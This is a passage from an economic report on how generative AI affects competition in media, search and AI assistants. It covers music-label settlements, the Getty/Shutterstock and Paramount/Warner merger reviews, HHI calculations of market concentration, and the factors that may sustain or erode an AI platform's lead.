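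The ban on downloads matters as much as the payment because it keeps songs made on Udio off Spotify, where they could compete with the labels' own recordings for listening. Under these terms, Udio, which could have been a rival to the labels, pays them to distribute their catalogues.

Suno kept more freedom in its settlement with Warner on 25 November 2025. It agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026. Only paying users would be able to download songs, with monthly limits, and artists could choose whether to allow the use of their names and voices. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner. Its songs could still reach other platforms, so it remained a competitor to Warner as well as a licensee. Universal and Sony did not join the settlement and were still suing Suno as of early 2026.

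With their large catalogues, the labels did better than most news publishers have in their dealings with AI firms. The settlements don't show how much of the money reaches musicians. They also do little for composers who write background music for adverts and whose customers may be content with any suitable track.

### How authorities review a media merger

Studios and other content companies have also responded by merging. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition in any line of commerce. Harm in one market is enough to make a merger illegal, so merger cases often depend on how the authorities define markets.

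They usually start with the hypothetical monopolist test. The reviewer imagines that one firm controls every seller of a product and asks whether it could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, often 5%. Suppose a picture agency sells 100 licences at £10 each, and each costs it £4 to supply:

- profit before the rise: 100 × £6 = £600
- profit at £10.50 if it loses 7 sales: 93 × £6.50 = £604.50
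- profit at £10.50 if it loses 15 sales: 85 × £6.50 = £552.50

The price rise would be profitable if only seven customers switched to AI images, and licensed pictures would then form a separate market. If 15 switched, the rise would be unprofitable and the reviewer would need to include AI images in the market.

The next step is to calculate concentration. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, the difference between (a + b)² and a² + b². Under their merger guidelines, US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that new competitors are entering or that past market shares no longer describe the market.

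### AI as a competitor in stock photography

Regulators have already accepted generative AI as a competitor in one media merger. Getty Images agreed in January 2025 to buy Shutterstock. Both license stock images, such as generic pictures of business meetings, and editorial images, such as photographs of football matches or politicians.

Britain's competition authority initially had concerns about both editorial and stock images. The companies offered to sell Shutterstock's editorial business and cap some stock image prices, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but the authority opened an in-depth investigation in November 2025. By February 2026 it had provisionally dropped its concern about stock images.

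The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026) found that a material proportion of customers were already using some AI-generated or AI-modified images, and that a quarter of those surveyed expected their use to grow considerably within two years. It also found that Adobe and Canva, which offer both stock images and AI tools, were strong competitors. The CMA concluded that large AI firms, which sell no photographs, would increasingly limit what Getty and Shutterstock could charge.

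It reached the opposite conclusion about editorial images. The merged company would have had around half or more of the UK market, and news organisations had few good alternatives. They were wary even of social media pictures, partly because they doubted their authenticity. They would presumably be even less willing to use an AI-generated photograph of a real event.

The CMA allowed the merger on condition that Shutterstock sell its whole editorial business, but Getty abandoned the deal instead, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026). The US Justice Department had cleared the merger. Charlie Beller, a senior antitrust official at the department, told broadcasters in an April 2026 speech that advances in AI during a stock photography investigation had meaningfully affected the department's assessment. According to Bloomberg's *DOJ signals antitrust shift on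 media deals as AI alters industry*, Beller called for "cautious humility" in judging media mergers while AI and streaming were changing the industry quickly. He also said that not every competitive concern needed federal enforcement.

### Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery

Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026 and renamed the combined company Skydance. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports a price of $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt. Warner had agreed in December 2025 to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix, but Paramount outbid Netflix with an offer of $31 a share for the whole company.

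Paramount argued that it needed Warner's scale to compete with Netflix. It also promised 30 cinema films, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Urges California AG to Support Warner Bros. Discovery Merger*. The Department of Justice largely accepted the argument about scale when it closed its eight-month investigation on 12 June 2026. It noted that Paramount and Warner had entered streaming late and had fewer subscribers than the three largest services, and it expected the merged company to compete more strongly. It is uncommon for the department to credit a merger with increasing competition, according to *A Merger Plot Twist*, a commentary by the law firm Weil.

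Twelve states disagreed and sued on 13 July, according to Axios' *States file lawsuit to block Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger* (2026). The State of California's *Complaint* (2026), which it filed jointly with the other eleven, concentrates on cinemas and cable television rather than streaming. The states calculated that the merger would exceed the threshold for presumed harm in three markets:

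| US market | Combined share | Rise in HHI | HHI after merger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide-release cinema films | over 27% | 359 | 2,074 |
| Films expected to be the biggest hits | over 30% | 445 | 2,427 |
| Basic cable channels | 27% | 321 | 2,007 |

In the first row, if the two studios had shares of 15% and 12%, the rise would be 2 × 15 × 12 = 360 points.

The states treated cinema films as a separate market from streaming because the customers are cinemas. If the studios raise their charges, a cinema can't switch to showing Netflix series. The states applied similar reasoning to cable companies, which need live channels for the packages they sell.

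For cinema films, the department gave more weight to recent entrants. It pointed to successful releases by Amazon MGM, A24 and other companies outside the traditional major studios, and questioned "rigid reliance on historical market shares". The states' film figures covered 2022 to 2025 and so left out these newer hits. But a few months of successful releases are weak evidence that newcomers can keep matching studios with decades of established franchises. The states considered those franchises a serious barrier to entry.

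A judge temporarily halted the merger in July, and the companies then agreed to wait until June 2027 or a ruling, whichever came first, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026). The states settled in September, before any court had resolved the disagreement. Law360's *Paramount Gets OK On Deal With State AGs Over Merger* reports that a federal judge approved the settlement as a "good faith approach" to the competition concerns. The settlement also requires a board to protect the independence of the company's news operations, which include CNN and CBS News.

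### Whether AI services should count as competitors

The case for counting AI tools as competitors rests on how quickly customers can change their habits. Merger review tries to predict competition over the next few years, but market shares reflect the past. In the Getty case, the evidence on AI changed so much during the investigation that the CMA reversed its view of stock images. If the CMA had ignored AI, it might have blocked a harmless merger or demanded an unnecessary sale.

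The main objection is that a service can compete for attention without limiting prices. People may watch Vibes instead of television tonight but still keep a streaming subscription when its price rises. In the Paramount case, the Department of Justice found that YouTube and TikTok compete for consumers' attention but do not appear to be substitutes for subscription streaming. A feed of short AI videos probably wouldn't count as a substitute either. The department's closing statement did not mention any AI service as a competitor, so the clearance is not a precedent for treating one that way.

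AI services can also disappear quickly, while a merger is hard to undo. If an authority had approved a studio merger in January 2026 because it expected competition from Sora to constrain the studios, that reason would no longer have applied by the end of March. The CMA had firmer evidence of competition from AI in stock images, since customers were already using AI and several well-funded companies supplied it.

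When an AI service depends on a licence for a studio's characters or a label's recordings, the owner may be able to limit how strongly the service competes with it, as the labels did with Udio's downloads. If two owners merged, the service would have fewer places to buy a licence. Content companies may welcome the extra bargaining power against much larger technology firms, but it could also raise licence prices for small AI developers that might otherwise challenge those firms.

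The evidence therefore supports counting AI services as competitors for particular products when customers are already switching to them, as they are for stock images. The Paramount case produced no evidence that cinemas were replacing major films with AI-generated ones, or that cable companies were replacing live news and sport with AI-generated programmes.

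## Measuring whether concentration falls or moves

In a merger case, lawyers argue over which companies belong in a market and then calculate how concentrated it is. The same method works for the business of answering questions, but the list of competitors is much less settled. A search engine, a chatbot and a local newspaper can all tell a resident when the hospital ward will close. Whether AI has made this business more concentrated depends on which of them count as competitors and on what has happened to the older companies.

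### Three possible outcomes

An entrant that replaces an incumbent doesn't necessarily reduce concentration. Chegg sold homework help to students, who were among the first to take up chatbots, and its share price collapsed in May 2023, as UCLA Anderson Review recounts. If ChatGPT replaces both the leading homework service and the leading programming forum, a single company will lead two markets that previously had different leaders.

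Alternatively, the incumbent may absorb the new technology, as Google has done in search. People have started typing longer, chatbot-style queries into Google, and Google answers many of them itself. According to Ahrefs figures cited by UCLA Anderson Review, about 46% of queries with seven or more words produced an AI Overview, compared with about 9.5% of single-word queries. Someone who might have switched to ChatGPT can get a similar answer without leaving Google. Google's share of searches then holds steady even as publishers lose visits.

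A new gatekeeper may also emerge above the old ones without replacing them. Consumer brands have long depended on large retailers to reach shoppers, and some shoppers now start with an AI assistant that sends them to a retailer. *State of AI 2026*, Huang's (2026) summary of research by the data firm Sensor Tower, puts generative AI's share of referrals above 1.5% at Walmart and Target, which have both integrated with assistants. Amazon's share is lower, partly because it limits AI crawlers' access. These shares are small, but a brand that sells through Walmart may eventually need the assistant to recommend it as well as Walmart to stock it. Similarly, when an assistant looks for news through a search engine, a newspaper needs the search engine to find its report and the assistant to choose it for the answer.

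### Current shares of search and of AI assistants

Google's share of conventional search has hardly changed. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) puts its yearly average between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010. According to Colorlib, the analytics firm StatCounter put Google's worldwide share at 89.9% in September 2026, with Bing at 5.3% and no other search engine above 1.4%. In the United States, Google had 85.2% and Bing 9.9%. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) gives Google's worldwide share for October as 91.05%.

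That stability is weak evidence about competition from AI, because these figures leave out chatbots. StatCounter also bases its figures on the visits that search engines send to websites, so it misses searches that end at an AI Overview.

For assistants, the answer depends heavily on what is counted. Sensor Tower (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of unique users, across its app and website, fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. The press reported Sensor Tower's May figures as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini, 10.3% for Claude and less than 5% for each other assistant. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini presumably counts towards each.

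ChatGPT's share is somewhat larger when measured by web visits. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Gemini's share rose from under 9% to 27 or 28%, and Claude's from about 2% to nearly 9%. Visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly level, so its share fell because visits to the others grew.

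However, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimated that mobile apps account for 83% of assistant use worldwide. When Graphite combined app sessions with web visits for September 2026, it estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total across six assistants and that no rival reached 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

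ChatGPT can have fewer than half the users and four fifths of the sessions partly because its users are more active. Huang gives about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the May user shares gives a rough measure of total time:

- ChatGPT: 46.4 × 215 ≈ 9,980
- Gemini: 27.7 × 100 = 2,770
- Claude: 10.3 × 120 ≈ 1,240

ChatGPT has 55% of the three services' users on this basis, but 71% of the time.

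Surveys suggest the opposite. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 44% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These figures count a person who tried Copilot once the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

### The HHI for assistants

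Sensor Tower's user shares give the following index:

- ChatGPT: 46.4² ≈ 2,153
- Gemini: 27.7² ≈ 767
- Claude: 10.3² ≈ 106
- total for these three: 3,026

The other 15.6% of the market belongs to assistants with less than 5% each. They add almost nothing to the HHI if there are dozens of them, and about 75 points at most if there are only a few, so the total is between about 3,030 and 3,100.

The other measures give anything from 2,300 to 6,700:

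| Unit of counting | ChatGPT's share | HHI |
|---|---:|---:|
| US adults who ever use each chatbot, February 2026 | 38% | about 2,300 |
| Users, May 2026 | 46% | 3,030–3,100 |
| Web visits, May 2026 | 53% | about 3,700 |
| App sessions and web visits, September 2026 | 81% | 6,600–6,700 |

Survey respondents could name several chatbots, so the percentages add up to 116, and the first row rescales them to total 100. All four results are above 1,800, the US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market. Measured by web visits, concentration has fallen a great deal, from an HHI of about 5,900 in June 2025. But one firm still dominates when measured by sessions, which probably track the number of questions people ask more closely than visits do.

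### Search and assistants as one market

Conventional search alone has an HHI of over 8,100, almost all of it from Google's 90% share (90² = 8,100). Including assistants in the same market lowers the HHI, because ChatGPT takes part of the combined market and Google has a much smaller share of assistants than of search.

How far it falls depends on how much weight assistants get. If w is their share of the combined market, then:

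- Google's share = 90 × (1 − w) + 27.7 × w
- ChatGPT's share = 46.4 × w

If assistants make up a quarter of the market, Google's share is 67.5 + 6.9 = 74.4% and ChatGPT's is 11.6%. The squares of these shares are about 5,539 and 135, and the smaller firms bring the total to about 5,700. Using Google's October share of 91% would raise the total to about 5,800.

This calculation mixes users with queries. The search shares stand in for queries, while the assistant shares count people, and one person may ask an assistant a single question a month and another fifty a day. The weight has to cover that difference as well as the relative size of the two groups, so it is worth seeing how the result changes:

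| Weight of assistants | Google's share | ChatGPT's share | HHI, to the nearest 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 8,100 |
| 10% | 84% | 5% | 7,100 |
| 25% | 74% | 12% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 59% | 23% | 4,000 |
| 75% | 43% | 35% | 3,200 |
| 100% | 28% | 46% | 3,100 |

No weight brings the index close to 1,800. Assistants would have to make up about 64% of the market before Google's share dropped below half.

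To compare the use of assistants with conventional search, Graphite counted only the roughly 52% of assistant sessions that would correspond to "asking" prompts, a category from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use that excludes tasks such as drafting an email. It estimated that search-like use of assistants in late 2025 was 28% of the size of conventional search worldwide and 17% in the United States, or 22% and 15% of the combined market.

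Google then had 71% of the combined market worldwide, down from 89% in 2023, and ChatGPT had 20%. The HHI would have fallen from at least 7,900 to about 5,500. In the United States, Google had 75% and ChatGPT 12%.

Graphite calls its adjustment an upper bound, since many "asking" prompts are requests for advice that nobody would have typed into a search engine. Its chief executive, who wrote the study, also discloses a financial interest in showing that search and AI are both large and growing. But OpenAI's figure, that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, suggests a similar weight. If Google has 90 searches, its conventional rivals have 10 and ChatGPT has 18, ChatGPT alone accounts for 15% of the total. A weight of 15 to 25% therefore seems reasonable for now.

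Google lost share in these figures without losing searches. Graphite found no decline in visits to search engines, and combined use of search and assistants rose by 26% worldwide between early 2023 and late 2025. Much of ChatGPT's share came from growth in this combined use.

### How attention can leave a fragmented market

The supply of news and other web content is much less concentrated than search. According to UCLA Anderson Review, seven websites received a quarter of all traffic in the browsing data that Padilla and colleagues used, while the 4.5 million or so least-visited sites shared another quarter. The data cover websites of every kind, so they give only a rough idea of concentration in news, but no news publisher has a share close to Google's 90% of search.

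When an AI answer replaces a visit to a publisher, attention moves from the fragmented business to the concentrated one. Take 1,000 questions about the news and 20 publishers of equal size. At first, people read every answer on a publisher's site, and each publisher supplies 5% of them. Later, Google supplies 300 of the answers itself and ChatGPT 100, which leaves 600 for the publishers, or 3% each:

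- HHI of answers before: 20 × 5² = 500
- HHI of answers after: 30² + 10² + 20 × 3² = 1,180

The concentration of answers has more than doubled. Over the same period, the index for search and assistants could have fallen from 8,100 to 5,700, as in the calculation above. Someone who looked only at search would report more competition, even though the public was getting its answers from fewer companies. The numbers of publishers and answers are invented, but the concentration of answers rises whenever large platforms take over answers that many small sites used to supply.

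There is some evidence of such a shift. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in Padilla and colleagues' data, traffic to the least-visited quarter of the web fell by 41.8% after people took up chatbots, while the 500 largest sites had no significant decline. More recently, The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that news shrank by 5% over a year, the only major category of website to shrink, while AI chatbots grew by 57%. Newspapers were losing readers long before this, so the comparison can't establish that the readers went to chatbots.

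Google's dealings with publishers can also change while its market share stays the same. Publishers' page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Google's share of search stayed at about 90% throughout.

### Whether chatbots and search engines are substitutes

The combined figures make sense only if chatbots and search engines compete with each other. The main evidence against this is that people who start using ChatGPT keep using Google. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* (2026) found that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in September 2025, and that the figure was still 95% in May 2026. It argues that this overlap should have shrunk as ChatGPT grew if people were replacing Google with it. Similarly, in a survey described in EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s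 shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*, 83.7% of Americans in Generation Z who used AI monthly also used a search engine at least once a day.

This rules out a mass departure from Google, but not much else. Nearly everyone online uses Google for something, so the overlap would be high whether or not chatbots were taking its queries. Someone who used to make 100 Google searches a month and now makes 60, taking the other 40 to ChatGPT, counts as a user of both. Similarweb acknowledges that it can't see substitution at the level of queries. Its data also leave out desktop apps and AI features inside other software, whose users may be the most likely to have changed their habits.

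The study by Padilla and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it tracked searches. The drop of about a fifth that it found began only after people had used chatbots for about five months, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Searches containing words such as "how" or "why" dropped sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. This suggests that people substitute chatbots for search when they have a question, but not when they want to get to their bank's home page. The evidence is only suggestive because people chose when to start using a chatbot.

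Search is free, so a competition authority can't base the hypothetical monopolist test on a 5% price rise. It can instead ask whether a firm that controlled all search engines could profitably make them worse, for example by showing more advertising. This test changes what the 95% overlap implies, because people who already use both services can easily move their next question to ChatGPT, which would make it harder for a search monopolist to profit from poorer results.

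Many people also use several assistants, which is known as multi-homing, though estimates vary. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) found that about half the participants in a browsing study used assistants, and around 40% of those used more than one. Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that the app-tracking firm Apptopia put the share at one in five.

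The answer may also differ for advertisers. In the early chatbot data, display advertising on other websites fell, but people saw as many search ads as before, because search ads mostly accompany searches that chatbots had not replaced. Advertisers trying to reach people searching for a shop then had little reason to treat ChatGPT as an alternative. This is starting to change. The share of US ChatGPT conversations with an ad rose from 14% in May 2026 to 26% in June, according to The Next Web.

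On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*). Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this designation, saying the law should classify a service by what it does, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links.

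The designation doesn't settle the question for competition law, because a safety regulator assesses whether a service exposes many people to similar risks, while a competition authority assesses whether one service constrains another. Britain's CMA set a different boundary, leaving the Gemini assistant out of Google's search designation.

The outcome of a competition case can depend on how the market is defined. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly in social media. The FTC had defined a narrow market for keeping up with friends and family, but the judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. The FTC appealed in January 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Google would similarly benefit from a market definition that included chatbots, but at present it would benefit less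 than Meta did, because it would still have about 75% of that market.

### The US merger thresholds

The current US merger guidelines date from December 2023. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

The HHI threshold of 1,800 dates from 1982. In 2010 the agencies relaxed the test to an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, and in 2023 they returned to the stricter numbers. The Trump administration kept them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave stability as a primary reason, according to The Global Legal Post.

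If Google bought Anthropic, which makes Claude, the HHI among assistants alone would rise by 2 × 27.7 × 10.3 ≈ 571 points, using the May user shares. In a combined market where assistants make up a quarter, it would rise by 2 × 74.4 × 2.6 ≈ 387 points. The agencies would presume harm under either market definition, as they would have under the 2010 thresholds.

These thresholds apply only to mergers. If OpenAI and Google raise a market's HHI by attracting users to their own products, they don't trigger the presumption, however high the HHI gets. A dominant firm may still break the law in how it keeps its position.

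### What the index leaves out

The HHI treats each company as independent, which probably overstates how hard some of them compete with each other. Google owns a minority stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which runs Bing, owns a large one in OpenAI. Counting each pair as a single firm would go too far, though, since a shareholder without control can't set the other company's terms.

Competing companies can also depend on the same supplier. Similarweb points out that several AI products rely on Google's search index to answer questions. A market split equally among five assistants would have an HHI of 2,000. If four of them got their web pages from Google's index and the fifth from Bing's, the HHI for the supply of search results would be 80² + 20² = 6,800. A publisher that Google ranked poorly would then have trouble appearing in four of the five assistants, even if those assistants competed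 hard for users.

Google also operates at several layers: it runs the index, writes answers from it, and owns Android and Chrome, through which many people reach both. A separate HHI for each layer can't show whether Google's strength in one helps it in another, and any such help is one reason its share of assistants may last.

Finally, the index gives every query the same weight, so a request for a pasta recipe counts as much as a question about how a candidate voted on hospital funding. An assistant with 5% of users could influence an election more than a much larger one if its users relied on it for political news and the larger one's users mainly wanted homework help. The index also can't show which publishers' work an assistant relies on, and users often can't tell either. Only 6.8% of US ChatGPT answers included a link to an outside source in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

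## Why an AI platform's lead may last or fade

In the year to May 2026, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI assistants fell from about three quarters to about half, and Gemini took most of the difference. An index of market shares measures such a change but can't predict whether it will continue. That depends on what the leader gains from being ahead and how much it would cost a rival to catch up. Some advantages are self-reinforcing because more users bring in money or information that improves the service, which attracts more users.

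### The cost of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Developing one costs about the same whether a million people use it or a billion. If development costs $10 billion a year, a firm with 50 million users has to recover $200 from each, while a firm with 500 million needs only $20. The larger firm can charge less or spend more on its next model.

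The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of this pays for answering users, so it isn't all a fixed cost, but very few newcomers could match the total.

A challenger can still break the cycle if investors fund its models before it has many customers, and so far they have been willing to. In January 2026, Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, according to a press report cited in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank.

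The leading models have also become hard to tell apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between competing answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. As such scores are usually read, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. OpenAI came fourth despite having by far the largest audience. High fixed costs seem to keep the number of frontier firms small, but they haven't yet led to a single dominant firm.

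### Learning from users' questions

Users show a developer where its assistant fails, for example by rephrasing a question or rating an answer poorly. The developer can use this information to improve the system, and having more users provides more of it, especially on rare subjects. Cooper and Arnao (2026) apply this argument to both search engines and AI assistants in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google’s General Search Services*, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. They say that Google's control of distribution keeps smaller rivals from gaining the users they need to improve.

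ICLE considers the effect weaker than on earlier platforms. One person's use of ChatGPT does little for the next person, whereas a social network becomes more valuable to each member as others join. ICLE also thinks private data matters less now that datasets are more abundant and developers can generate synthetic training data. Each extra question presumably helps less as well, since a developer learns almost nothing new from another request for a pasta recipe after the first million.

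ChatGPT's record supports ICLE. It had roughly 86% of chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, so if learning from users' questions were decisive, it should have pulled away from its rivals. Google caught up, but it also had decades of search records to learn from. Claude is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had neither a large consumer audience nor a search engine. However, this evidence concerns the general quality of the models. An assistant also needs a search index to find the report about the hospital ward, and heavy use may still give the owner of a large index an advantage.

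### Default placement and Apple's deal with Google

Many people keep using whatever service their phone or browser opens first. Being the default brings in users, and the platform uses the revenue from them to pay for its next default contract. This cycle breaks if a rival is good enough for people to seek it out, or if a court or regulator restricts these contracts.

Offering people a choice has had little effect by itself. Cooper and Arnao cite research that found that the choice screens required by the EU's Digital Markets Act reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%. This could mean that habits are strong or that most people prefer Google, and it's impossible to tell which from the figure alone.

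OpenAI built ChatGPT's audience without owning a phone operating system or a major browser, so default placement isn't essential. Gemini's rise is harder to interpret because Google could promote it to a huge existing audience, but Google's models also improved at the same time.

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multiyear collaboration under which Apple would build its next models on Gemini and use them to power AI features, including a new version of Siri, the iPhone's assistant. In February 2026, Cooper and Arnao described the deal as extending Google's exclusive default agreements to AI assistants.

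Details Apple gave in June weaken the comparison with search. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none" (MacDailyNews, 2026, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*). Apple runs its models on its own devices and on servers that use its Private Cloud Compute system. In iOS 27, the Siri app opens with Siri but lets users switch to ChatGPT at any time (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

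Google therefore supplies technology for the default assistant, while Apple keeps the relationship with the user. If Google doesn't receive the questions, it can't learn from them or sell advertising beside them. Apple might later be able to change suppliers without users having to learn a new app. But the deal gives Google a very large customer, and ICLE notes that reliance on another firm's technology can create strategic dependence. The deal could also draw some casual questions away from ChatGPT, because iPhone owners get Siri automatically but have to choose ChatGPT. Those questions would count as use of Siri rather than Gemini, so Gemini's market share would understate Google's role.

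### Memory and advertising

Leaving an AI service becomes harder as people tell it more, because they lose what it knows about them. Suppose someone has spent months asking an assistant about a parent's medical treatment, and the hospital then announces that the ward will close. An assistant that remembers those conversations can explain what the closure means for the parent, but a new one would need to be told the whole story again.

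This effect would be weaker if users could take their stored conversations to another service and that service could use them. Cooper and Arnao cite research in which businesses struggled to process unstructured data that consumers had brought with them. Records of rambling conversations could pose the same problem.

People can also use several assistants rather than switch from one to another all at once. A rival can then attract them one question at a time, and they can gradually build up a history with it. This seems to be roughly what happened to ChatGPT, whose web visits stayed level while visits to Gemini and Claude grew. ChatGPT's users still spent about twice as long with it each month as Gemini's users spent with Gemini. Stored memory may be part of the reason, but habit or a better product would also explain the difference.

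Advertising creates another cycle. A large audience attracts advertisers, and their money can pay for a better free service, which brings in more people. Google already has the advertisers and can support Gemini with income from search. OpenAI is building its own advertising business, but more ads could make ChatGPT worse and push people towards a rival. The share of US ChatGPT conversations with an ad nearly doubled between May and June 2026, but this increase is too recent to show whether users mind.

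### Open models and falling costs

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that even models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the most capable models by a year or less. It concluded that a firm would struggle to keep an advantage based on a fixed level of capability.

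The gap nearly disappeared in 2024 and reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The open-weight developer DeepSeek scored 1,424 on Arena in March 2026, which implies that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. But many tasks don't require the preferred answer. A newspaper that wants to transcribe council meetings can use an open model if OpenAI raises its prices. Open models have had less effect on ChatGPT's and Gemini's positions with the public, who use a finished service and rarely choose the model behind it.

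Using a model of a given quality has also become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 13-fold a year.

The price of an AI capability falls more slowly as the capability gets older. It falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter after two years, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first firm to reach a new level of capability can charge a premium for a short time, before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a firm makes money from a technical lead only while it keeps renewing that lead.

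Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark costs are only a rough guide to what customers pay. Estimates also vary between tests. Earlier research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Investors may also be covering some of the cost, in which case prices could rise again.

Cheaper AI helps incumbents as well as challengers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the frontier firms are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, OpenAI cut the cost of reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science from about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Falling costs make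 it easier to build an adequate assistant, but a newcomer still has to find users and get access to a good search index.

### What a dominant supplier could charge

One firm may nevertheless keep its lead. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. In one sector, many firms use AI to make slightly different products, and new firms enter whenever they can cover their costs. The other sector, for example care work, doesn't use AI.

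The supplier can charge a usage fee, which depends on how much AI a firm uses, and an access fee, a fixed sum for using it at all. The usage fee raises the cost of each unit, and firms pass it on with a percentage markup:

price = cost per unit × σ ÷ (σ − 1)

Here σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If σ is 4, a usage fee of £3 per unit raises the price by £4.

The access fee reduces the number of firms that can survive:

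number of firms = customers' spending ÷ (σ × (F + φ))

F is a fixed cost that every firm pays anyway, and φ is the access fee. If spending is £1.2 billion and F is £1 million, the sector supports 300 firms. An access fee of £500,000 cuts that to 200. Customers lose a third of the variety even if the remaining products cost the same. In a news market, the missing firms might be small local papers that couldn't afford the fee.

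Firms can refuse to buy if the fees make AI more expensive than doing without it. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier:

highest usage fee = d × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − w

In this formula, d is the cost of making a unit without AI, and w is the wage cost that remains with it. If d is £10, w is £4 and σ is still 4, the limits are:

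- with no access fee: £10 − £4 = £6
- with an access fee of half F: £8.74 − £4 = £4.74
- with an access fee equal to F: £7.94 − £4 = £3.94

The supplier typically uses both fees and sets them on this frontier. If a regulator capped the usage fee at £4.74, the supplier could add an access fee of £500,000, which would again leave only 200 firms. Capping one fee shifts profit to the other, so a regulator would need to control both.

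These numbers are calculated with wages and total spending held fixed. In the full model, workers displaced by AI crowd into the other sector and drive down wages there. The cheaper labour limits what the AI supplier can charge. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can be hurt again when the supplier raises its fees, because consumer prices go up. A small increase doesn't lead employers to take them back, because each firm either adopts AI or doesn't.

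The model shows what a lasting monopoly could cost, but it doesn't describe the market in 2026, when several firms offer AI models of similar quality. It also assumes that all the supplier's profits leave the country, which fits Britain better than the United States. Athey and Scott Morton note that open AI models could keep prices down, and that regulators who cut profits too far might discourage investment in better AI.

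Small firms may do better when many AI suppliers compete. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models a market that new AI producers can keep entering. In the model, large firms adopt AI first because they can more easily bear the fixed cost, so concentration among AI's customers rises. Once about 15% of firms have adopted AI, smaller adopters begin to win back market share. The paper's estimate of US adoption is about 18%, which is past that point.

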